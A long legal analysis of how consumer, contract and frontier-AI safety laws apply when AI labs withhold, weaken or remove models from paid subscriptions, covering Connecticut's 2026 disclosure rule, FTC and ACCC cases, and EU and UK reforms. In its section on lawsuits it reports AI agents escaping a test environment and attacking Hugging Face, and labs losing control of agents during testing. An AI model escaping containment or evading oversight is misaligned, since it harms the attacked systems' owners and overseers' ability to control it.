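Since 1 October 2026, large AI companies have had to tell Connecticut subscribers, before they pay, whether the company can remove functions. Older subscription laws mostly govern how customers sign up and cancel. A lab can often remove the best model from the example plan without breaking any of those older laws.

### Connecticut's AI subscription law

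The Connecticut legislature passed two versions of this rule in one session. Section 1 of SB 5, published as Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), covered any paid AI product, however few people used it. The governor signed that bill on 27 May, and six days later he signed HB 5222, which repealed section 1 and replaced it with a narrower rule. The rule now in force is section 46 of Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

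The act applies to a company that does business in Connecticut and produces a generative AI system with more than one million users a month, if the system is open to the public for personal use and the company sells it by subscription. The customer must live in Connecticut, but the million users need not, so the major labs easily pass the threshold. The legislature's research office explains that the definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context (OLR, 2026), so a freelance programmer gets no protection here either.

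A covered company may not start or renew a subscription, or charge for one, until it has given the customer a written notice of the key terms and the customer has accepted them in writing. For a new subscription, the notice must include enough information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy. That includes:

- any limits on quantity or quality that the company may impose, including limits it imposes because of something the customer does;
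- whether the company has discretion to limit or remove any function, or to reduce its quantity or quality.

A visible fallback and silent weakening both limit quality depending on what the customer asks, so the notice would have to mention either one. If the law covers Claude, and Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and its hidden safeguard in October instead of June, Anthropic would have had to warn Connecticut subscribers before they paid that it might weaken some answers, but it would not have had to mark the affected answers.

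The law has less effect when a seller releases a model only to vetted organisations. The plan never included that model, so its absence isn't obviously a limit on the plan. The attorney general could still argue that a reasonable consumer needs to know the plan excludes it when the seller advertises "our most capable models".

### Whether the law covers text chatbots

The second version may have narrowed the rule more than the legislature intended. It defines a generative AI system as technology that uses machine learning "to generate images, audio or video", which seems to exclude chatbots that produce only text.

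The rest of the definition suggests that it also covers text chatbots. It includes "any system utilizing deep learning, natural language processing" or similarly complex techniques, and text chatbots are built on natural language processing. A lab would answer that these techniques are only examples of how a system might make images, audio or video, and OLR's summary fits that reading. The attorney general could point to the list of limits that the notice must cover, which mentions tokens and transcription services. Transcription turns speech into text, so a service that only transcribes doesn't generate images, audio or video.

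The wording may come from a different part of SB 5. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes a rule on labelling AI-generated content that also applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users. That rule covers audio, images and video, according to the National Law Review. If the drafters borrowed the definition from there, they probably left out text content by accident, but a court would still have to apply the definition as written.

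This gap may not matter for most large subscriptions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all generate images, and the law requires disclosure about "any functionality" of a covered system, which would include the text models in the same app. Claude's coverage is less certain because people use it mainly for text and code, though its apps can speak answers aloud, which is arguably generating audio. A lab that relied on the gap would avoid giving one notice but risk a lawsuit to test whether the law applies.

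### A notice for the example plan

Suppose the example plan includes 200 hours a week with the best public model and has the five-hour cap on security work. The seller might show Connecticut buyers this text before they pay, above a button marked "I accept these terms":

> This plan includes up to 200 hours a week with our best publicly available model, including up to five hours of security work. If you ask about some topics in hacking or biology, a weaker model may answer, and we will tell you when it does. We can remove any model or feature, or reduce its quality, at any time during your subscription. This plan does not include our stronger models, which only vetted organisations can use.

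The law clearly requires every sentence except the last. The button is probably enough, because the law does not prescribe any screen or wording for the acceptance (Subscription Insider, *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals*, 2026).

The sentence about removing models gives no reason for removing them, and Connecticut law doesn't require one. The same sentence would probably fail as a variation clause in a European contract. A seller that wanted one text for both markets could write that it may remove a model "if we find evidence that it could cause serious harm", but it would then give up its freedom to remove models for other reasons.

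A renewal notice has to cover only limits and powers that are new or have changed. Suppose a seller has disclosed that it can remove models, and it removes its strongest one on 10 March. Because of that disclosure, the removal doesn't break the Connecticut law, but the seller must disclose the new limit before charging a monthly subscriber $200 for a renewal on 1 April. An annual subscriber might wait most of a year for the same notice, since the law doesn't require one mid-term.

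The acceptance requirement could be much more disruptive. Read literally, it bars a lab from collecting a renewal fee until the customer has accepted in writing, which could mean 12 acceptances a year on a monthly plan. If customers ignored the email, their subscriptions would lapse. A lab could argue that acceptance at sign-up still counts when nothing has changed, since the act doesn't say each renewal needs a new one. That argument is weaker once the lab removes a model.

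### Disclosure without a ban

The act does not limit how a company uses the discretion it has disclosed. Its text includes no reason, but a ban would have been hard to write. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a company that could not change a plan would probably promise less in it.

A ban could also have forced a lab to keep supplying a dangerous model. Another part of SB 5 protects lab employees who report catastrophic risks. Its definition of those risks includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Legislators concerned about such risks probably did not want to penalise a lab for withdrawing a model that posed them.

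Disclosure can also weaken a customer's legal position. A subscriber who has agreed in writing that the seller can remove any model will find it harder to argue that a removal was a surprise or breached the implied covenant of good faith.

### Enforcement and other states

Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it, individually or as a class. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, and according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the penalty is up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits* mentions a 60-day period in which companies may be allowed to fix violations. That seems to be a mistake, since FPF describes the period as part of SB 5's rules on AI in employment, and section 46 has no equivalent.

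No enforcement action appears to have become public in the law's first two months, and enforcement may not be a priority. Two weeks before the law took effect, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, listed consumers' new rights in *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026). The list covered chatbots for children and AI in the workplace but not AI subscriptions. Tong also said that big technology companies know their AI race is "reckless and potentially catastrophic", so he would probably rather pursue a lab for releasing a dangerous model than for withdrawing one.

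Inside Privacy called Connecticut's law the first AI-specific subscription law it had seen, and no other state appears to have passed one since. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI's Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* suggests that payment pages may have to describe models and usage caps as clearly as prices. A lab that builds such a page for Connecticut might find it easier to show it to everyone, so the law could influence what buyers elsewhere see.

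### American renewal and cancellation rules

The main federal statute on online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It applies when a seller keeps charging until the customer cancels. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

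"Material terms" could mean only the terms of the renewal, such as the price and billing date, or could include limits on the product itself. The FTC took the wider view in a 2021 case against MoviePass, which sold a cinema ticket a day for $9.95 a month. According to the FTC, the company invalidated the passwords of its heaviest users and secretly blocked groups of subscribers once their tickets had cost it too much. The FTC argued that MoviePass broke ROSCA by not disclosing these obstacles at sign-up. MoviePass settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

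If the FTC was right, a lab that hides a usage cap, or hides that it weakens answers, violates ROSCA as soon as it charges a new customer. But the statute has no rule about changes made later. The FTC could argue that someone who agreed to pay for one set of models has not consented to pay for a worse set, though that would be a very broad reading of consent.

The FTC tried to go further in October 2024 with its click-to-cancel rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. The rule would also have banned misrepresenting any material fact when selling a renewing subscription, including false claims about a plan's models. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects. In early 2026 the FTC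 started again by asking the public what a new rule should contain. A new rule would still have to go through several more stages, so ROSCA is likely to remain the main federal law on renewing subscriptions for some time.

Breaking ROSCA can be expensive even without the new rule. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The case did not cover what Prime included, so members who objected when Amazon added advertisements to Prime Video during the lawsuit had to sue separately.

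The FTC's pending case against Uber is slightly more relevant to the problem of a changed model, because it also concerns what members got for their money. The FTC alleges that cancelling Uber One could take up to 23 screens and 32 actions, while Uber says most people can do it in 20 seconds. The judge allowed a claim about $25 in savings to continue, but it concerns a promise Uber made when it sold the membership, and the FTC does not accuse Uber of withdrawing a benefit later.

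Some state laws address later changes. California's renewal law requires a clear notice, with instructions for cancelling, when a seller makes a material change to the terms of a renewing plan. It is debatable whether removing a model counts, because the renewal terms listed in the law are things such as the charge, the length of the plan and the cancellation policy, not the contents of the product.

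Connecticut also has a general renewal law, separate from its AI law, with new protections that took effect on 1 July (Lockhart, 2026, *'Click to cancel' rule now protects CT consumers from auto-renewal*). Businesses must send customers an annual reminder that describes the goods or services, gives the cost and frequency of renewal, and explains how to cancel, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong*. The seller of the example plan could probably satisfy this with "AI subscription, $200 a month, cancel here", without disclosing that its best model was no longer available.

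### Microsoft's undisclosed cheaper plan

An Australian case shows how a seller can mislead subscribers while accurately telling them they can cancel. In October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the personal and family versions of its Microsoft 365 office software and raised their prices in Australia.

| Annual plan | Old price | Price with Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
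| Personal | A$109 | A$159 | 46% |
| Family | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |

Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could pay the new price or cancel. They had a third choice, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which sued in October 2025, Microsoft did not mention this plan in its two emails or its blog post. Subscribers saw it only if they started to cancel.

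The following month, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to a Classic plan. It is unclear whether the Federal Court has since ruled or the parties have settled, so for now the case shows what the regulator thinks the law requires.

The ACCC relied on the general ban on misleading conduct, which applies to any message a seller sends its customers. The same theory would cover a lab that removed something from its product, even though Microsoft had added something. Suppose the seller of the example plan removes its best model and emails subscribers that they can stay at $200 or cancel. If the email doesn't mention that the seller also offers a $100 plan with all the remaining models, it is misleading in much the same way. An announcement of a safety withdrawal should therefore list every option the customer has, including cheaper ones.

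### British and European reforms

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets detailed rules for subscriptions, but they are not yet in force. The government has delayed them from spring 2026, apparently to spring 2027. Sellers will have to give key information before the sale, send regular reminders and make it easy to cancel. Customers will get 14 days to change their minds when they sign up, and again when a free trial turns into a paid plan or a plan renews for a year or more.

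The second cooling-off period could help a British annual subscriber who renews and then discovers that the best model is no longer available. A subscriber who renewed in January and lost the model in March would still have to rely on the older rules about contract changes.

EU consumers can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, and since 19 June 2026 sellers have had to provide a clearly labelled online function for doing so. The right is useful to people who subscribe for a new model and lose it almost at once, as Fable 5's first customers did. They don't have to show that the lab did anything wrong, but the lab can usually keep part of the price if the customer asked for the service to start immediately.

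The European Commission has been preparing the Digital Fairness Act, partly to address manipulative website design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, and businesses normally get time to adapt, so the act is unlikely to apply before 2028. The Commission's plans for subscriptions have dealt mainly with signing up and cancelling, so a European subscriber who loses access to a model will probably still depend on Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive.

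### How well cancellation protects subscribers

If subscribers can leave easily, the law may not need to do anything more when a lab withholds a model. A monthly subscriber who is unhappy with the change can stop paying within weeks and try a rival. No court has to decide whether the advertising was misleading or the model was really dangerous. For a customer who can lose at most part of one $200 payment, this is a better remedy than a lawsuit.

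It works only for customers who notice the change and act on it. Silent weakening keeps customers from noticing, and many people are slow to act. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied ten popular subscription services and found that cancellations jumped when a customer's payment card expired and the customer had to actively choose to continue. They estimated that such inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service. An AI subscriber who uses the plan every day is probably more attentive than the average customer in that study, but one who opens it twice a month may keep paying long after the best model is gone.

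An easy exit helps annual subscribers much less, because cancelling normally stops only the next renewal. Some annual contracts billed monthly also carry an exit fee. The US government sued Adobe in 2024, alleging that it hid a fee of half the remaining payments. The table adds such a fee to the earlier example, in which the seller removes the best model after two months and gives no refunds.

| How the subscriber pays | Already paid for the time left | Cost of leaving early |
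|---|---|---|
| $200 a month | About $133 | Nothing more |
| $2,000 in advance | About $1,667 | Nothing more |
| A year's contract, about $167 a month, with an exit fee of half the remaining payments | Nothing | About $833 |

A customer who paid in advance would benefit far more from a refund for the unused months than from a simpler cancellation page. EU subscribers can usually get that refund under Article 19, while American subscribers mostly depend on the seller's refund policy.

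A third group has lost work that a refund of the fee would not cover. Suppose a retired engineer has spent 60 hours building a family history research assistant on the example plan's best model, writing instructions and correcting mistakes until it could read old parish registers reliably. He can cancel in two clicks and save $200 a month. But instructions that suit one model may not suit another, so he might have to repeat much of the work elsewhere, and he may reasonably decide to keep paying for a worse model. A few weeks' warning would help him more than the right to cancel, because he could test a replacement while the old model still ran. A lab can practically give that warning when it retires an ageing model, but much less so when it has just discovered that the model can break into hospital computer systems.

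Cancelling also helps only if another company sells what the customer has lost. A hobbyist who looks for software flaws might cancel Claude because Fable passes those requests to a weaker model. But OpenAI also limits the public version of GPT-6 Astra to defensive security work, so the hobbyist may have to apply for vetted access at one of the two companies or settle for a less capable model elsewhere.

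## Whether a safety reason is a defence

A lab that withholds a model usually says the model was dangerous. This is almost no defence to a false advertising claim, but a lab can win a contract dispute on this ground if it has documents to support it. Talking about safety also creates legal risks. In the autumn of 2026, prosecutors and campaigners quoted AI companies' own warnings and safety promises in lawsuits that accused them of moving too fast.

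### What a good motive changes

Misleading conduct generally does not require bad intent. If the seller of the example plan removes its best model to protect hospitals but leaves the model's name on the plan page, the page is still false.

Motive can affect what the customer recovers. In the United States, a customer who sues for fraud has to show that the seller knew its claim was false or made it recklessly. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act also spares a seller from damages if it proves that it made an honest error despite reasonable procedures to prevent it, and then remedies the error. A seller that left a plan page up for a day after an emergency withdrawal might qualify, but one that left it up for months would not.

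The safety reason a seller gives can also be misleading in itself. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive expressly covers false information about a trader's motives. Suppose a seller announces that it has paused a model "for safety reasons" when it has run short of chips. A subscriber might wait out a safety pause but cancel on learning that the company had sold more service than it could supply, so the false reason could easily affect that decision.

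Under the US unfairness test, safety counts as a benefit to weigh against the customer's injury. Most of the people whom the seller protects never bought the plan, but the statute refers to benefits "to consumers or to competition", and hospital patients are presumably consumers. The benefit must come from the practice that the FTC is challenging. A seller that removes a model to protect hospitals therefore couldn't use that benefit to justify keeping quiet about the removal, since the silence usually protects nobody. Some California courts apply a looser test under the state's Unfair Competition Law and weigh the harm against the "reasons, justifications and motives" of the business, so a lab's sincere concern for safety would help its defence more there.

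A good reason helps most in contract disputes. An American seller with a clear variation clause mainly has to show that it used its discretion honestly. In the EU, the contract must have stated the reason beforehand, so a German judge who believed a lab's account of the danger could still rule against it if the contract didn't include that reason.

British courts look at how the company reached its decision. In Braganza v BP Shipping (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared at sea, and his employer refused to pay his widow a death benefit because it concluded that he had killed himself. The contract left that judgment to the company. The Supreme Court ruled for the widow, by three judges to two, because the company lacked strong enough evidence for such a serious finding. Courts scrutinise employment contracts more closely than most, but a lab whose terms allow it to remove a model "if we consider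 it dangerous" should expect a court to examine its evidence in a similar way.

### Proving that safety was the reason

An American subscriber who alleges bad faith has to prove it. In Europe, the seller would probably have to show that it met the conditions for changing the service, and in Australia it has to show that it needed the contract term it relied on. A seller with little evidence for its safety reason could therefore succeed in the United States but fail in Europe or Australia.

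| Record | What it helps to prove | How an opponent might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results from before the restriction | The lab knew of a real danger | Models already on sale can do the same thing |
| A published framework with a risk threshold | The lab chose the rule before it knew which customers would lose | The threshold is vague, or the lab changed it just before using it |
| A dated decision that names who made it and the options they rejected | The stated reason was the real one | Lawyers wrote it after the first complaint |
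| Later adjustments | The lab narrowed the restriction as its safeguards improved | The restriction stayed after the danger had passed |

Anthropic had strong test results for Claude Mythos Preview and a dated announcement, but its decision to withhold the model did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra after the model reached "Critical" on the company's own risk scale, so it can point to a category it had defined in advance. An American court might accept either record, since a company can make an honest judgement without following a formula. OpenAI's record would be more useful in Europe, where customers should be able to foresee from the contract when a change might come, but only if the subscription terms referred to the scale.

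The most persuasive way to test a safety reason is to compare the withheld model with what people can already use. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. A subscriber could make the same argument against a lab that withholds a model. If people can already use the $20 model to break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing the $200 model does little for safety.

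The order of events also affects whether a court would believe the safety explanation. If the seller's testers reported the danger on 10 March, three executives signed a decision on 12 March, and the seller withdrew the model the next day, the explanation would be hard to challenge. If the finance department had warned of a chip shortage in February, the seller had withdrawn the model on 1 March, and the first tests had come three weeks later, few judges would believe it, even if the tests found a serious danger.

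American courts can limit who sees sensitive evidence and keep it out of the public file, so a lab should be able to defend itself without publishing dangerous details, such as how to hack a hospital. Legal advice is harder to protect, because a lab that tells the court it relied on its lawyers' view of the danger may have to hand over what the lawyers wrote.

### Restrictions that also save money

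Most safety restrictions have some commercial benefit, and one that slows down less careful developers can also slow down competitors. Anthropic gave a safety reason for the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, for example, but in the passage that Willison quotes, it added that using safeguards to enforce its ban on building competing models "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

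Contract law doesn't require pure motives. In Third Story Music v. Waits, a record company turned down an album for its own reasons and won. It is more useful to ask whether the lab would have restricted the model even if doing so had saved it nothing. This test is adapted from Mt. Healthy v. Doyle (1977), in which a school board had dropped a teacher partly because he had called a radio station. The US Supreme Court asked whether the board would have made the same decision if he hadn't called. Courts in consumer cases don't have to apply this test, but it would be a sensible way to decide most cases in which the lab had mixed motives.

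A shortage of computing power is the easiest motive to test for, because it affects every subscriber, not only those who do security work. If everyone's allowed hours fall and then recover when a new data centre opens, safety probably wasn't the main reason for the cut.

Price is also fairly easy to assess. A model can't have been too dangerous to sell if anyone can get it by moving to a $500 plan. But if customers on that plan have to prove who they are and what work they do, the higher price might pay for the checks. Anthropic's vetting scheme does quite well on this point, because individuals on any paid plan can apply for the lowest tier of Mythos access.

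A restriction on rivals is much harder to judge, since its scope will look the same whether the lab's motive was safety or competition. Anthropic said it feared developers with weaker protections than its own. That is a coherent safety reason, but a company that wanted to slow down its competitors would say the same thing. It might help to know whether the lab also limits its staff's use of the model for the same research, or exempts a business partner whose security is no better than a rival's.

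If a lab limits security work both to prevent misuse and because it is short of computing power, giving only the safety reason could be called a half-truth. Stating both reasons avoids that problem, though it is less flattering to the lab.

### Government orders

The June order raises a different question, because Anthropic didn't want to withdraw Fable 5. American contract law generally excuses a party that can't perform because of a government order, provided that it didn't cause the problem and hadn't accepted the risk. California's Civil Code excuses a party from performing when "operation of law" prevents it, but only to the extent that it does.

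That limit gives American subscribers an argument, because the order covered only foreign nationals and Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic would answer that it could not tell foreign nationals from other users that evening, so it had to shut the model down to comply. This answer seems strong for the first few days and weaker with each week in which Anthropic might have built a nationality check. Subscribers could also argue that Anthropic brought the order on itself by launching the model with safeguards that outsiders got around. But almost all software has some flaw, and Anthropic disputed that this one justified a recall.

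An informal government request is a weaker excuse than an order, but it can be enough. In Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas (1976), an aircraft maker delivered jets late because officials had pressed it to prioritise production for the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court held that informal pressure could excuse the delay because the government had formal powers to back its requests. OpenAI, which was asked in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, could make the same argument. The argument would be much weaker for a company that had suggested the request to the government.

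An excuse protects the seller from damages for failing to supply a service, but it doesn't normally entitle the seller to keep the money paid for it. After New York ordered gyms to close during the pandemic in 2020, the owner of New York Sports Clubs agreed with the state's attorney general to stop charging members and to credit them for the closed days. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took the view that customers should usually get a full refund when public health rules stopped a business from providing any service. In the EU, a customer's right to a lower price for a defective digital service doesn't depend on whether the seller was at fault.

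The sums are small when only one model disappears. An annual subscription to the example plan costs $2,000, or about $99 for 18 days. If the plan is worth a quarter less without its best model, the seller owes the subscriber about $25.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have used the power to order these measures.

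### Safety promises as enforceable claims

A lab can also get into legal trouble by releasing a model. Most frontier labs publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Until recently, a lab that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment.

California changed that with SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

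| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a published framework | Large developers must follow their own | The same | A voluntary code adds this to the act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks |
| False safety statements | Banned if materially false or misleading, with a good-faith exception | The same | Fines for misleading information given to the Commission |
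| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

Both state laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), so they cover the biggest labs. They target catastrophic risk. California's definition, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as Connecticut's SB 5 and covers expert-level help with biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. A false claim that a chatbot gives safe medical advice would fall outside these laws and under ordinary consumer law.

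Good faith is a defence under SB 53 in a way that it isn't for ordinary advertising. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A lab that honestly and carefully underestimates its model's ability to make weapons is therefore protected under SB 53, though it could still face a claim that it misled its customers. Legislators added the exception late, in the same round of changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

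The framework rule may matter more than the rule on statements. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework". If a lab writes in its framework that it won't release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, it must now keep that commitment unless it changes the framework. It has to publish any material change with its reasons, and Davis Polk describes the same requirement in New York.

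A lab probably couldn't then tell subscribers that the law forced it to withhold a model, at least not in the way that Anthropic could in June. The lab wrote the framework, knew about it when it advertised the plan, and can amend it. A court might well decide that a company can't escape one promise by pointing to another that it chose to make. The framework would still be strong evidence of good faith.

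Both laws also require a public report when a lab launches a new frontier model. In New York, the report must include "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A rule that sends biology questions to a weaker model seems to be such a restriction, and a safeguard that quietly weakens answers about building AI arguably is too.

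Consumer law can apply to safety promises without a special statute. The FTC has long treated a company that breaks its published privacy policy as deceiving its customers, and a safety framework is a similar kind of document. The best counterargument comes from a shareholder suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's ethics code. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit held that investors could not sue over the code because it set out aspirations rather than facts. "We put safety first" is also an aspiration, but anyone with access to the test results can check whether a company kept a promise such as "We will not release a model rated Critical without these safeguards."

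The EU rule is nearly the same. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the trader has told them that it follows the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the AI Act's code of practice, which commits them to go ahead with a model only if its serious risks are acceptable. A lab that advertised its signature to European customers and then went ahead despite a failed risk assessment would risk liability under both the Directive and the AI Act.

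### Lawsuits over moving too fast

The clearest accusation that a lab broke its own framework comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It alleged that OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without the safeguards that its framework required for a model with high hacking ability. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The ambiguity would help OpenAI under SB 53, because it makes a good-faith reading easier to defend. It would help less against a deception claim, because a seller is liable if any reasonable reading of its statement is false. California doesn't appear to have acted on the allegation.

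The state lawsuits against OpenAI rest mostly on ordinary consumer law. Florida sued in June, claiming that OpenAI released and marketed ChatGPT while hiding serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT*, 2026). In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that all eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, and of breaking a pledge to use more of its computing power for safety research.

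California's own suit, filed on 16 November, is about models that OpenAI had not released. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control but failed to follow its own internal policies. The company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

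Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, points out that most of the other states treat these incidents as something OpenAI hid from ChatGPT users, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked computers, and the public, as the victims. California's approach is more worrying for a lab that withholds a model. A dangerous model can still do harm while it is kept from subscribers, and "we are holding this model back until it is safe" may lead buyers to believe that the lab has it under control. In August a group of state attorneys general had already complained that OpenAI never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was either secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General (2026)).

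The FTC has also changed direction. In early 2025 it was asking whether technology platforms wrongly denied people service. On 30 September 2026, one day after the industry signed its voluntary accord at the White House, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). CBS News reports that the FTC has since demanded documents about safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The EU's AI Office has also asked both companies for information, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

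Four nonprofit groups went furthest, asking a San Francisco court on 12 November to freeze the development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs say of such warnings that "Defendants are not wrong." No defendant had responded by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

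The Buist plaintiffs are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow down, while the nonprofits are suing the same companies in the same city for allegedly refusing to stop. No court appears to have decided whether any of these accusations is true.

### A promised model above the threshold

Suppose the seller of the example plan has advertised "The new model arrives next month". It has also promised, in a published framework, not to release any model that can break into hospital networks unless its safeguards stop 99% of attempts. In March its testers find that the new model can do this and that its safeguards stop only 90% of attempts.

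If the seller releases the model on time, it keeps its promise to subscribers but violates its own safety framework. If it waits, 10,000 people who joined for the new model might each want a month's $200 fee back, a total of $2 million. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so an executive who looked only at those two figures would release the model.

Those figures leave out most of the risk. California can also seek $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, the penalty reported in the OpenAI case (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a judge counted one violation for each of the 10,000 customers who relied on the safety promise, the total could reach $25 million. A hospital that lost its systems could sue for far more. The cost of waiting is limited, because no subscriber paid more than the price of the plan,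 and many will be content with the models they have.

Each of the seller's two promises can also be used as evidence that it mishandled the other. The framework shows that the seller knew the release depended on unfinished tests, so advertising an unconditional date was risky from the start. Conversely, if the records of the release decision include a message such as "marketing has already announced April", the state could argue that the seller never applied its framework honestly, and the seller would find it hard to claim the good-faith exception in SB 53.

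The seller might want to lower the threshold to 90%. SB 53 allows it to amend the framework if it publishes the change and a justification, and some frameworks already provide for changes. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But a seller that lowered the threshold a week after failing its own test, with a release date approaching, would have to explain publicly why 90% was now enough.

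## What courts and regulators can order

A seller that misleads subscribers about a withheld model may have to compensate them, pay a fine or change its advertising, but it is much less likely to have to release the model. No court appears to have ordered an AI company to do that, and most of the available remedies couldn't require it.

| Remedy | What the seller must do | Could it force a release? |
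|---|---|---|
| Refund or restitution | Return some or all of the fee | No |
| Damages, including a price premium | Pay for the difference between what it promised and what it supplied | No |
| Civil penalty | Pay the government | No |
| Right to cancel | Let customers leave, sometimes with money back | No |
| Corrected advertising | Withdraw the claim or publish a correction | No |
| Injunction | Stop an unlawful practice | Rarely, because the seller can usually change the advertisement instead |
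| Specific performance | Carry out the contract | In principle |

A seller that promises more than it supplies can correct this by supplying more or promising less, and courts usually let the seller choose. Kahn, for example, seeks damages, restitution and an injunction against Anthropic's misleading statements. He does not ask the court to make Anthropic give Max subscribers twenty times Pro's monthly usage.

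Courts and regulators can order a company to correct its advertising, which can be embarrassing. In Warner-Lambert v. FTC (1977), a federal appeals court upheld an order that made the maker of Listerine mouthwash say in its next $10 million or so of advertising that the product did not help prevent colds. A similar order could require a lab to say on its plan page that the plan excludes its strongest model, but the lab could still withhold that model.

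At least one American order has required a company to delete AI models rather than provide them. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

### Orders to supply a named model

Specific performance is a court order to do what a contract requires. American and English judges treat it as an exceptional remedy. They ask first whether money would compensate the customer, and then whether the court could supervise the work.

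In Co-operative Insurance v Argyll (1997), the House of Lords refused to make Safeway reopen a loss-making supermarket in Sheffield, although its lease required it to keep trading. The landlord could have damages, but the judges did not want to rule repeatedly on whether Safeway was running the shop properly. An order to provide a frontier model would be harder to supervise, because a court would have to decide how fast the model must run and whether an update has turned it into a different one.

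Judges sometimes order a company to keep supplying a product. In Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil (1975), a federal appeals court ordered Amoco to keep supplying propane for housing developments in Missouri because the buyer probably couldn't find another long-term supply. A subscriber could make the same argument about a model that no rival can match.

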